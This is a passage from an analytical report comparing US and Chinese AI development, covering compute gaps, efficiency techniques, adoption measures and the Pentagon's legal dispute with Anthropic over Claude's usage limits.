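The two comparisons also cover different dates. The ratio of ten is a projection for the end of 2026, while the models now on sale were built with chips that developers installed earlier. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that American export controls were also slow to take effect. In October 2022, Washington restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Officials expected this to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017. Instead, Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links but not their processing, and sold them to China as A800s. It later sold the similar H800, on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model.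 Washington did not block either chip until October 2023.

CSIS attributes DeepSeek's success largely to the flaws in those first controls. The delay can hardly explain Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced almost three years after the rules changed.

### Methods that followers can copy

Diminishing returns to compute explain less of this difference than they seem to. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, a tenfold gap in compute can look small in points. But it should not look short in months, because the logarithm in the formula already accounts for diminishing returns. Returns have not collapsed recently either. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

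The formula's main flaw is that it treats compute as the only source of progress. Developers also find better methods. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Two years ago the leader had about a tenth of its present compute, but it also had methods that needed about eight times as much compute for the same result. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and today's methods would easily beat that older leader. If both countries use the same methods, the formula becomes

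lag in years = ln(ratio) / (ln(compute growth) + ln(efficiency growth))

With a tenfold gap, this gives 12 months, about half the first answer. A delay in copying lengthens the lag again.

| Compute ratio | Compute alone | Same methods, copied at once | Same methods, copied six months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 23 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 6.2 to 1 | 18 months | 10 months | 13 months |
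| 3.5 to 1 | 13 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 2 to 1 | 7 months | 4 months | 7 months |

If copying is instant, Parrack's ratio gives a gap of seven months, the same as the average gap in tests. The match is weak evidence, because nobody knows how long copying really takes, and Pilz and Khan's ratio is about three times as large as Parrack's.

Methods spread quickly. Developers publish papers, and CNAS mentions a belief that DeepSeek picked up some of OpenAI's know-how either through distillation or from conversations at Silicon Valley parties. American companies also learn from DeepSeek. CSIS found that they had already discovered some of its techniques and kept them secret, but that others were new and American companies were adapting them for their own models.

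### What Chinese developers do with fewer chips

Scarce compute has pushed Chinese developers to work harder on efficiency. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described their main methods to a US House committee. The most important is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token, so it needs about 44 billion operations per token instead of the 470 billion it would need if it used every parameter.

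Laboratories have also reduced the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek's sparse attention compares each token only with the earlier ones most likely to matter. In a text of 100,000 tokens, a token has 50,000 others before it on average. Comparing it with only 2,000 of them would require a twenty-fifth of the comparisons, not counting the work of choosing which tokens to compare. Moonshot combines ordinary attention with a linear form, in which computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. An industry analyst quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) estimated that Chinese laboratories had cut the complexity of these calculations by an order of magnitude.

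Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* credits DeepSeek with two more methods. Multi-head Latent Attention saves memory by storing a compressed record of earlier text. Group Relative Policy Optimization is a form of reinforcement learning that grades several answers to the same question against one another, so developers don't have to train a second model to estimate how good each answer should be. Moonshot also built Kimi K2 Thinking to run on 4-bit numbers.

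Many of these methods mainly make models cheaper to run, but Chinese developers have also raised scores without much more training compute. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about 4.0×10^24 FLOP to train and scored 139 on the ECI. A Qwen3 model released that July took 4.8×10^24 and scored 145. That gain nearly matched the frontier's pace with only a fifth more compute, although better data and distillation may account for part of it. Scores then stopped rising for a while. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2, both from late 2025, also scored about 145.

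OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, took about as much compute as the Qwen3 model and scored 140. This fits the idea that Chinese developers get more from a small amount of compute. But OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later and had presumably put its main effort into that model.

An efficiency gain narrows the gap only while the leader lacks it. Once DeepSeek publishes a method, an American company with ten times the chips can use it too. CSIS quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that companies put such savings into training smarter models.

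### Customers, hidden models and distillation

American developers also use much of their compute to serve customers; OpenAI used about half in 2025. If American developers as a group used half this way and Chinese developers a quarter, the tenfold ratio would drop to 6.7 to 1 for research, and the first formula would give 19 months instead of 23. For the ratio to fall to 2 to 1, American developers would have to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers while Chinese developers used none of theirs.

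Tests may also understate the American lead. Besides longer safety testing and models held back from release, scaling01 cites model size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while a remark by the chief executive of the coding company Cursor suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion. Needing a larger model to reach similar scores is a disadvantage that the scores do not show. Correcting for these factors might add a month or two to the measured lag, but the mismatch with computing power is about 16 months.

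Distillation could account for more. If it made compute go three times as far, in line with Epoch's rough guess, the remaining gap would be 12 months by the first formula and six to seven months by the second. Distillation and shared methods together could therefore produce the observed lag, even if the compute ratio really is ten. Shared methods and a smaller compute ratio between the leading laboratories could also produce it without any distillation, so we can't tell from the lag alone which explanation is right.

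### Developers under the same export rules

Comparing developers within one country shows how well compute predicts model quality when export rules are the same for all of them. Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 make this comparison possible for four American developers.

| Developer | Compute in H100 equivalents | Best ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps just under 2 million | 154 |
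| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 152 |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 150 |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | 147 |

The two columns rank the developers in the same order. xAI had about a third of Google DeepMind's compute and was almost seven points behind, which is just under six months at the frontier's recent pace. The formula with shared methods also gives about six months. The agreement could be luck, because there are only four companies and the figure for Google DeepMind is very uncertain.

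Meta doesn't fit the pattern. It owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than twice Anthropic's minimum. Even if its frontier laboratory used only half of that, the laboratory would have roughly matched Anthropic's minimum. Yet in May 2026, Epoch AI described Meta as still trying to catch up.

The order among the other four didn't last either. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model on the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 found Google behind the Chinese developers. Extra chips bought in 2026 can't explain Anthropic's rise, because its staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview in February. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025.

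The compute in a single training run is an even worse guide. In February 2025 xAI announced Grok 3, which took 3.5×10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same month, and it scored three points higher with about a tenth of the compute. R1, released a month earlier, has the same score as Grok 3 and took about a ninetieth of the compute. R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are reasoning models, which gives them an advantage that has little to do with the size of the training run.

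ByteDance and DeepSeek show a similar contrast in China, though the figures are vaguer. ByteDance has TikTok's revenue and, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, trains its flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund that owns it had about 50,000 Nvidia chips from the H100's generation, 30,000 of them weakened H20s. Yet it was DeepSeek that came within three points of the American frontier that January, though ByteDance had China's top model on Arena a year later.

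Good models also lead to more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its quarterly spending on compute reportedly doubled to about $6 billion in the second quarter. Some of the link between compute and quality therefore exists because developers spend the revenue from good models on chips.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

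The ECI gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, so a projection based on the early gap would have been badly wrong. American dominance had looked "almost unassailable" in 2022, according to The Information's *Why America's AI Dream Is Failing to Launch*.

In July 2025 CNAS expected the capability gap to widen if technical trends continued and export controls increasingly constrained China. A rough test of that forecast is how far leading Chinese models lagged behind American ones at release. Each lag is given as a range, measured from the American models that scored just above and just below the Chinese model.

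| Chinese model | Release | Months behind on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 1 to 4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 3 to 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | About 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5 to 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 (estimated score) | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

CNAS's forecast looked right by November 2025, when the lag had roughly doubled. But by July 2026 the lag was only about a month longer than a year earlier, a difference well within the scores' margin of error. The forecast's conditions were only partly met, because Washington loosened its policy on H200 sales in January 2026.

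The opposite forecast, that China would take the lead at the frontier, has not clearly come true either. The State of AI Report, which made that prediction, has recorded no Chinese model in first place on Arena's overall ranking.

In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. American models lead by 12 to 24 months if policymakers tighten chip controls and curb distillation, and by only a few months if they don't. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for these policies, so it gains if readers believe the policies would make a large difference. But the 12-to-24-month range is consistent with an estimate Anthropic cites, that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. That translates to a lead of 24 months by the first formula and 13 by the second.

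Together, the two scenarios cover most possible outcomes, so they are hard to prove wrong. But the first is becoming testable, because Washington restricted chip rentals in November and American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation. A lag of five months in July 2026 would grow to 12 by January 2028 if Chinese developers made only 11 months' worth of progress in those 18 months.

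### Does compute decide the later gap?

Anthropic argues that a lead in compute is self-reinforcing, because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and because AI models increasingly do the research themselves. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when the models are equally good. At that rate, a Chinese laboratory working entirely on its own would make about six months' progress while its American rival made 12. A five-month lag would grow to almost 11 months after one year and 16 after two.

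Nothing like that happened between July 2025 and July 2026. AI may not yet have sped up research that much, or Chinese developers may have made up most of the difference by copying.

Copying could also keep the lag steady for a long time. The further behind a developer is, the more it can learn from others using little compute, so the lag may settle where the compute saved by copying makes up for the developer's smaller supply. This would explain why the lag has stayed within months while the compute gap widened. It would also explain why no Chinese developer has overtaken the American frontier, since a developer that catches up has much less left to copy.

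Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* goes further and treats a gap of months as effectively a tie. It considers the rate of progress as important as the gap on a given day. This view is reasonable for a technology that will develop over decades, but less convincing for hacking, where whoever first has a model that finds new security flaws can exploit them before others fix them.

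So far, compute has predicted later gaps between models no better than present ones. Among American developers, compute estimates for the end of 2025 matched model scores at the time but not the order seven months later. China's lag behind the United States has risen and fallen with no clear trend. But all these results come from a period when Chinese developers could rent restricted chips abroad and collect American models' outputs on a large scale. The case that compute decides who leads will be much stronger if the next few Chinese flagships arrive nine months or more behind. If they stay four to eight months behind despite restrictions on both practices, published methods and Chinese engineering must be the main reasons the gap is so small.

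## What does wide use of AI show that model tests do not?

A model that scores well on tests does little for a country until people use it. The best Chinese and American models are only months apart, so how much people, companies and governments use AI could matter more to national power than which country built the better model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

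### Ding's argument from history

General-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer improve work in most industries but take decades to do so. Ding thinks a country gains most from them by training enough ordinary engineers and technicians to fit the technology into its factories and offices, even if the inventors live elsewhere. In his view, these technologies are overlooked in the common account of how countries rise, which is that they invent something, dominate the new industry and live off the profits.

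Ding's first case is industrial Britain, which had many practical mechanics to spread machinery through its workshops, while France put more of its effort into training an elite of engineers. In the late nineteenth century, German companies dominated new industries such as synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and standardised parts, along with colleges that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japanese companies led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. Japan did not, which Ding attributes to the wider spread of computers through the American economy.

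Three cases are too few to rule out other explanations. The United States also had a huge home market and plenty of coal and iron, and Japan's property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s. The effects took decades, so the theory is little help in predicting which country will be stronger in 2028.

The main objection is that frontier AI may give its first developer an advantage that older technologies did not. An AI model can help build its successor, so the leader might pull away before others finish copying. Software also reaches users within hours, while factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors. There is little evidence for the objection so far, since China has stayed within months of the frontier with far less computing power. But the objection is mainly about models that do most of the research themselves, and gaps between earlier models are weak evidence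 about those.

Beijing's strategy of fast adoption is closer to Ding's view. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost any mental task. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) gives factory productivity as an example of what Beijing wants instead. But the policy may not succeed in spreading AI. Ding has argued that China is better at inventing technologies than at diffusing them, and CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds it unclear whether China has any advantage in diffusion.

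### How many people use AI

The broadest comparison of countries is Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. Microsoft bases the estimates on anonymous usage records from its own software, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, its internet access and its population.

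Two news reports give the main results for the second quarter: RYT9 (2026), from Thailand, and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from China.

| Country | Share of people aged 15 to 64 using AI, second quarter of 2026 | Home to a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% | No |
| Singapore | 64.3% | No |
| South Korea | 40.6% | No |
| United States | 33.0% | Yes |
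| Japan | 24.7% | No |
| World | 18.8% | |

The United States ranked only 21st in AI use, and it held the same place in the first quarter, just behind Hungary and Taiwan. China was outside the top 25 that quarter, so its usage rate was at most 30.2 per cent. Using AI heavily and building it are different achievements, and Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduces separate indices for frontier models, infrastructure and use.

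A share of the population also does not measure the total number of users. The United States has roughly 220 million people of working age, so 33 per cent is about 73 million. China has around 970 million and would have more users than the United States if just 8 per cent of them used AI.

Microsoft's figure for China is among its least reliable. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) reports that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that some countries without enough data get a regional average. The measure also excludes AI built into other software, so it misses people who use AI only through a messaging app or word processor. Microsoft sells AI services in most of the countries it ranks and benefits when governments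 want to rank higher, though this gives it no obvious reason to place the United States 21st.

Counting users also gives the same weight to someone who asked a chatbot one question as to a programmer who runs AI agents all day, so it would miss nearly all of the recent growth in coding with agents. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of the world's working-age people using AI rose from 15.1 to 17.8 per cent. Over roughly the same period, the number of code changes that AI agents helped to make on GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing software, rose from 83,000 a month to 2.3 million.

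### Use per head, from one company's records

Anthropic's Economic Index measures how much people in each country use its Claude models. A country's score is its share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means that the two shares are equal. Australia accounted for 1.6 per cent of use in a sample of a million conversations from February 2026 and scored 4.1, which implies that it has about 0.4 per cent of the working-age population.

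Australia came seventh in Claude use per person, after Singapore, Israel, Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States and Canada. Small rich countries do well here too, and income explains much of the pattern. Anthropic found that 1 per cent higher income per person went with 0.7 per cent higher use per person, so people in a country twice as rich as another would be expected to use Claude about 60 per cent more. The leaders by total use were the United States, India, Japan, Britain and South Korea, according to Anthropic's January 2026 report.

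The United States is fifth on Anthropic's measure of AI use and 21st on Microsoft's, while the United Arab Emirates is first on Microsoft's and missing from Anthropic's top seven. The rankings differ partly because Microsoft counts people, while Anthropic counts conversations, and only those of its own customers. If everyone in a country switched from Claude to ChatGPT, the country's score on Anthropic's measure would fall to zero even though its people used AI as much as before.

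Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so its data can't measure how much people there use AI. Chinese users who reach Claude through a server in another country may add to that country's score in Anthropic's index. The index is therefore useful for studying how income affects the use of a service in countries where people can buy it, but not for comparing the United States with China.

### Why surveys of companies disagree

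Business surveys disagree even more, and a single survey can put either country ahead depending on the question. A 2024 survey of AI decision-makers at 1,600 companies, conducted for the software company SAS, found that 83 per cent of Chinese companies used generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of American ones. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Companies Lead World in AI Adoption Rate* reports that the United States led in full implementation, with 24 per cent compared with China's 19 per cent.

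Newer surveys are better but do not cover China. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey in which research teams at three central banks and an Australian university asked nearly 6,000 senior managers the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69 per cent of businesses across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI. Yet Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts AI use among American businesses at only 17 to 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026.

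Both surveys could be accurate. An economy might have 90 small companies, of which 10 per cent use AI, and ten large ones, of which 80 per cent do. If every company counts equally, 17 per cent use AI. If the large companies employ 70 per cent of the workers, weighting companies by number of employees gives 59 per cent. The wording of the question also matters. Depending on how it is phrased, a manager may say yes if anyone in the company has tried a chatbot, or only if AI is part of regular production. A comparison between countries therefore needs the same questions and the same weighting, and nobody appears to have done this recently for the United States and China.

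### What 1,181 AI companies build

*AI Development in the United States and China*, an August 2026 study by RAND, takes another approach by comparing 743 American and 438 Chinese companies that develop AI. RAND is an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) and other coverage called the study a survey, but RAND didn't question the companies.

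An abridged Chinese edition of the study describes the method. The researchers collected 26,629 candidate companies from employment histories, scientific papers, patents and lists of AI companies. They kept only businesses with direct evidence of developing AI themselves, such as a named model or a research department. AI search agents, running mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then looked up what each company makes and for whom. People checked 25 randomly chosen companies without seeing the agents' answers, and the researchers dropped every variable on which the people and the agents agreed less than 90 per cent of the time.

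The check of the agents' answers against human answers is fairly weak. If the two match for 23 of 25 companies, agreement is 92 per cent, but the true rate could easily be as low as 75 per cent. The researchers also found less public information about Chinese companies, so they treat several of the Chinese counts as minimums.

About 19 per cent of AI companies in both the United States and China build foundation models, the general models that others adapt. Similar shares use the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models (28 per cent in the United States and 27 per cent in China). The companies differ in what they sell. Among the American companies, 61 per cent make only software, compared with 26 per cent of the Chinese ones. 虎嗅网's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026) adds that 12 per cent of the Chinese companies work on humanoid robots, compared with 2 per cent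 of the American ones.

The advantage that commentators inferred from these percentages, that China is ahead in putting AI into the physical economy, looks much smaller when each percentage is multiplied by its sample size.

| Field | Share of Chinese companies | Share of US companies | Approximate number in China | Approximate number in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 30% | 15% | 130 | 110 |
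| Transport | 26% | 15% | 115 | 110 |
| Energy | 12% | 6% | 55 | 45 |
| Humanoid robots | 12% | 2% | 55 | 15 |
| Health and life sciences | 17% | 28% | 75 | 210 |
| Scientific research | 5% | 10% | 20 | 75 |
| Cybersecurity | 3% | 7% | 15 | 50 |

Chinese AI companies are twice as likely as American ones to work on manufacturing, but the two countries have similar numbers of such companies because the American sample is larger. The Chinese count is several times higher only in humanoid robots. The counts do not adjust for company size, so a start-up has the same weight as a carmaker.

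RAND's study describes which customers each country's AI developers are trying to serve. It leaves out companies that only use AI, so it can't show how many factories or hospitals have adopted the technology. The data are from January and February 2026.

Robot installations are a closer measure of what has reached factories. China accounted for 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. But most of these machines repeat fixed movements. Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026) says that traditional industrial robots use little AI, and that Japanese and European companies hold about 85 per cent of the traditional market. Installations therefore show that China has many factories that could adopt AI-controlled robots later, but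 they are little evidence of how much AI those factories use now.

### Whose models people choose

The measures so far describe use inside a country. Tokens, downloads and revenue can show how widely people worldwide use a country's models, which is better evidence of its developers' commercial strength and influence abroad.

RAND's study also includes data from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to about 300 models. In late 2024 American models processed 85 to 90 per cent of the tokens that went through the seven most popular models, and Chinese models processed almost none. By April 2026 the two countries were roughly level. Six of the nine suppliers with the most traffic were Chinese. Price was an important reason, because the Chinese models performed almost as well on many development tasks for a quarter to a fifth of the cost.

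OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price and comfortable with open-weight models, and nobody knows what share of the world's traffic the service handles. Its data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. A separate RAND analysis of web traffic put the Chinese share at about 13 per cent, up from 3 per cent. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) used the same kind of data for an earlier period, tracking visits to the main chatbots' websites from 135 countries between April 2024 and May 2025 (RAND, 2026). Website visits miss phone apps and programs that call a model directly, so neither 13 nor 50 per cent is China's true share of world use.

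Tokens are also an awkward unit. If one model needs 5,000 tokens for a job that another finishes in 2,000, its token count is two and a half times as high for the same result. Revenue avoids this problem but depends on price. If Chinese models process half of all tokens at a quarter of the American price, they earn only 20 per cent of the revenue. At a fifth of the price, they earn 17 per cent. A low revenue share can therefore mean few users or low prices, a difference that matters more for judging influence than for judging who can afford more chips.

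Downloads are the weakest of these measures. A company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, or download it every night for an automated software test and never use it for anything else. Companies can also copy a model internally without downloading it again. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. The committee wants Washington to support an American alternative, so it gains from presenting the spread as a threat. But it is right that the use is hard to track, because a company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to tell anyone.

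The committee describes open-weight models as part of a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, also treat them as a means of influence and want more support for American ones. But a developer has less control over someone who has downloaded its model than over a customer of its online service, because it can cut off the customer, while the downloaded copy keeps working. Users become dependent later, if they build products around the model and then need new versions.

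Popularity abroad can also reflect a lack of choice. Microsoft (2026) found that, in the second half of 2025, DeepSeek's share was highest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in any of these countries. DeepSeek's growth in Africa is better evidence of influence, because many Africans can choose American services. Microsoft attributes this growth partly to promotion and partnerships with companies such as Huawei. Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that diplomacy sways ordinary users, although China talks to more governments about AI than the United States does, and does so earlier. They also note that most people use free versions, so they never see the difference in price.

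### Does heavy use make a country's developers stronger?

Revenue is the best-supported way that deployment helps a developer build its next model. Anthropic's sales more than tripled in early 2026, and its spending on compute rose soon after. But the money goes to the developer, even when its users are in another country. Subscriptions sold in Singapore help pay for chips in America, which is one reason Singapore's very high use of AI has not produced a frontier developer there. Developers also earn nothing directly from people who run open-weight models on their own machines, so DeepSeek earns less from its popularity than OpenAI would from the same number of paying customers.

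Investors can also pay for chips long before customers do. CIW puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though Chinese state funds make the comparison uncertain. American developers therefore depend less on current sales than their Chinese rivals do.

In the short run, more use can slow a developer down, because chips being used to serve customers can't run experiments. This affects a Chinese company short of chips more than an American one.

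The case for user data is stronger for robots than for language models. The Chinese companies with the most consumer data have not consistently built the best language models. But the web contains little information about how to grip a part or move through a warehouse, and the commission's *Two Loops* argues that open models will spread through Chinese factories and produce such data. The developer of an open model doesn't receive this data automatically, but in China the factory and the developer often belong to the same group. RAND found that 56.6 per cent of Chinese AI developers were part of a diversified group, compared with 28.8 per cent of American ones, and that 16 per cent worked mainly for their own group's use. It is therefore plausible that factory data will improve these developers' models, but the published evidence only shows who owns the companies, not that their models have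 improved as a result.

Domestic demand could also help Chinese chipmakers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China's protected market lets companies cut costs, pay for research and justify larger factories. That is reasonable in the long run, but Huawei can't fill its current orders, so another million Chinese users would add to its backlog without increasing the number of chips it makes now.

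Ding's mechanism is higher productivity across the economy, which has hardly appeared yet in any of the four countries in the central banks' survey. Nearly 70 per cent of businesses there use AI, but NBER reports that its effects on employment and productivity have been small. This is only weak evidence against Ding, because the gains from a new technology can take decades to appear. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but economic historians date the large gain in factory productivity to the 1920s, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around the motors.

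## Can a state use what its companies build?

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index while the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's models from its systems. A country can have the best model even if its armed forces use a different one, because a government needs much more than a successful company to adopt a model.

| Condition | What it requires | What outsiders can see |
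|---|---|---|
| Legal access | A contract or law that permits the uses the state wants | Usage policies, contract terms, court records |
| Security clearance | Vetted staff, premises and cloud services | Announced approvals |
| Secure computing | Accelerators on networks with no link to the internet | Very little |
| Staff | People who have a clearance and know both AI and the military task | Job advertisements, training courses |
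| Testing | Trials of each model on realistic military work | Few published results |
| Doctrine | Rules on what a model may decide and who answers for mistakes | Published directives and manuals |

Anthropic had met the security conditions before its dispute with the Pentagon over the legal condition. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the government approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work, and a month later the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Even with the company cleared, cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version of Claude before anyone uses it in operations.

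The amount of secure computing a state needs depends on how many people will use the model. A model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters stored at four bits each, takes up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so five chips can hold the model, and a standard eight-chip server can run it for a small team. Serving hundreds of thousands of military staff on a closed network takes far more chips, and the military can't use spare ones in a public cloud when demand rises.

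A government may also not know what its companies' models can do. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that laboratories don't always disclose the abilities of models they use only internally. They propose that the president survey the laboratories every quarter under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence. They also expect military adoption to lag until commanders trust the models to work reliably.

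### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

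In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law was written before AI could do what it now can with data on Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

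Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

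Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave its reasons in a memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during a war, that it had asked for an "approval role" in operations, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael later explained that the approval role referred to Anthropic's December offer to let the Pentagon call the company to request an exception to one of the two limits. This would have left officers waiting for a company's permission in the middle of an operation, though Anthropic had presented it as flexibility.

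*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon on these grounds. Thayer's think tank, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration, but the concern about uncertainty would apply to any supplier that reserves a say over lawful military uses. Anthropic could reply that its limits were known in advance, so commanders could plan around them.

### Two courts and two laws

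The courts split partly because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under that law on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had denied the company a hearing beforehand and had no reasonable basis for treating it as a saboteur. Her order also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

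On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The designation rests on a 2018 law that the majority read as covering any person who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as accepting that Anthropic had "noble intentions". The judges found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

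The judges also looked at different stages of a model's life cycle. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic can't change or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. The appeals court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both points are sound. A military that distrusts its supplier can keep the copy it has tested, but after 12 months that copy would be further behind the frontier than Chinese models have been on average since 2023.

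On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request, as Vincent (2026) reported for the defence news site DefenseScoop. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the designation stays in force in the meantime.

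### What the ban cost the American military

The Pentagon gave itself 180 days, until around the end of August, to remove Claude, but took until early October. The Korean news site inews24, relaying a BBC report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, including Maven Smart System, a data platform run by Palantir, where Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems.

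The switch probably hurt the military more through lost staff time than through lost capability. American companies keep overtaking one another, so the Pentagon could replace one frontier supplier with another that was at most a few months behind. A country with a single frontier developer would have had to accept the company's terms, compel it or buy abroad. The number of frontier developers in a country therefore affects state power in a way that its best model's score does not measure.

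The government did not fully follow its own ban either. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, five weeks after the designation, and news reports that month said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as a sign that it did not really fear sabotage. The episode also suggests that officials will find a way around a ban when they want a capability they can't get elsewhere, in this case Mythos's unusual ability to find security flaws.

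### What Chinese purchasing records show

The Chinese military can get legal access more easily. It can download open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot and run them without telling the developer. A developer that objected, as Anthropic did, could not take back weights the military had already downloaded. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires organisations to help with state intelligence work.

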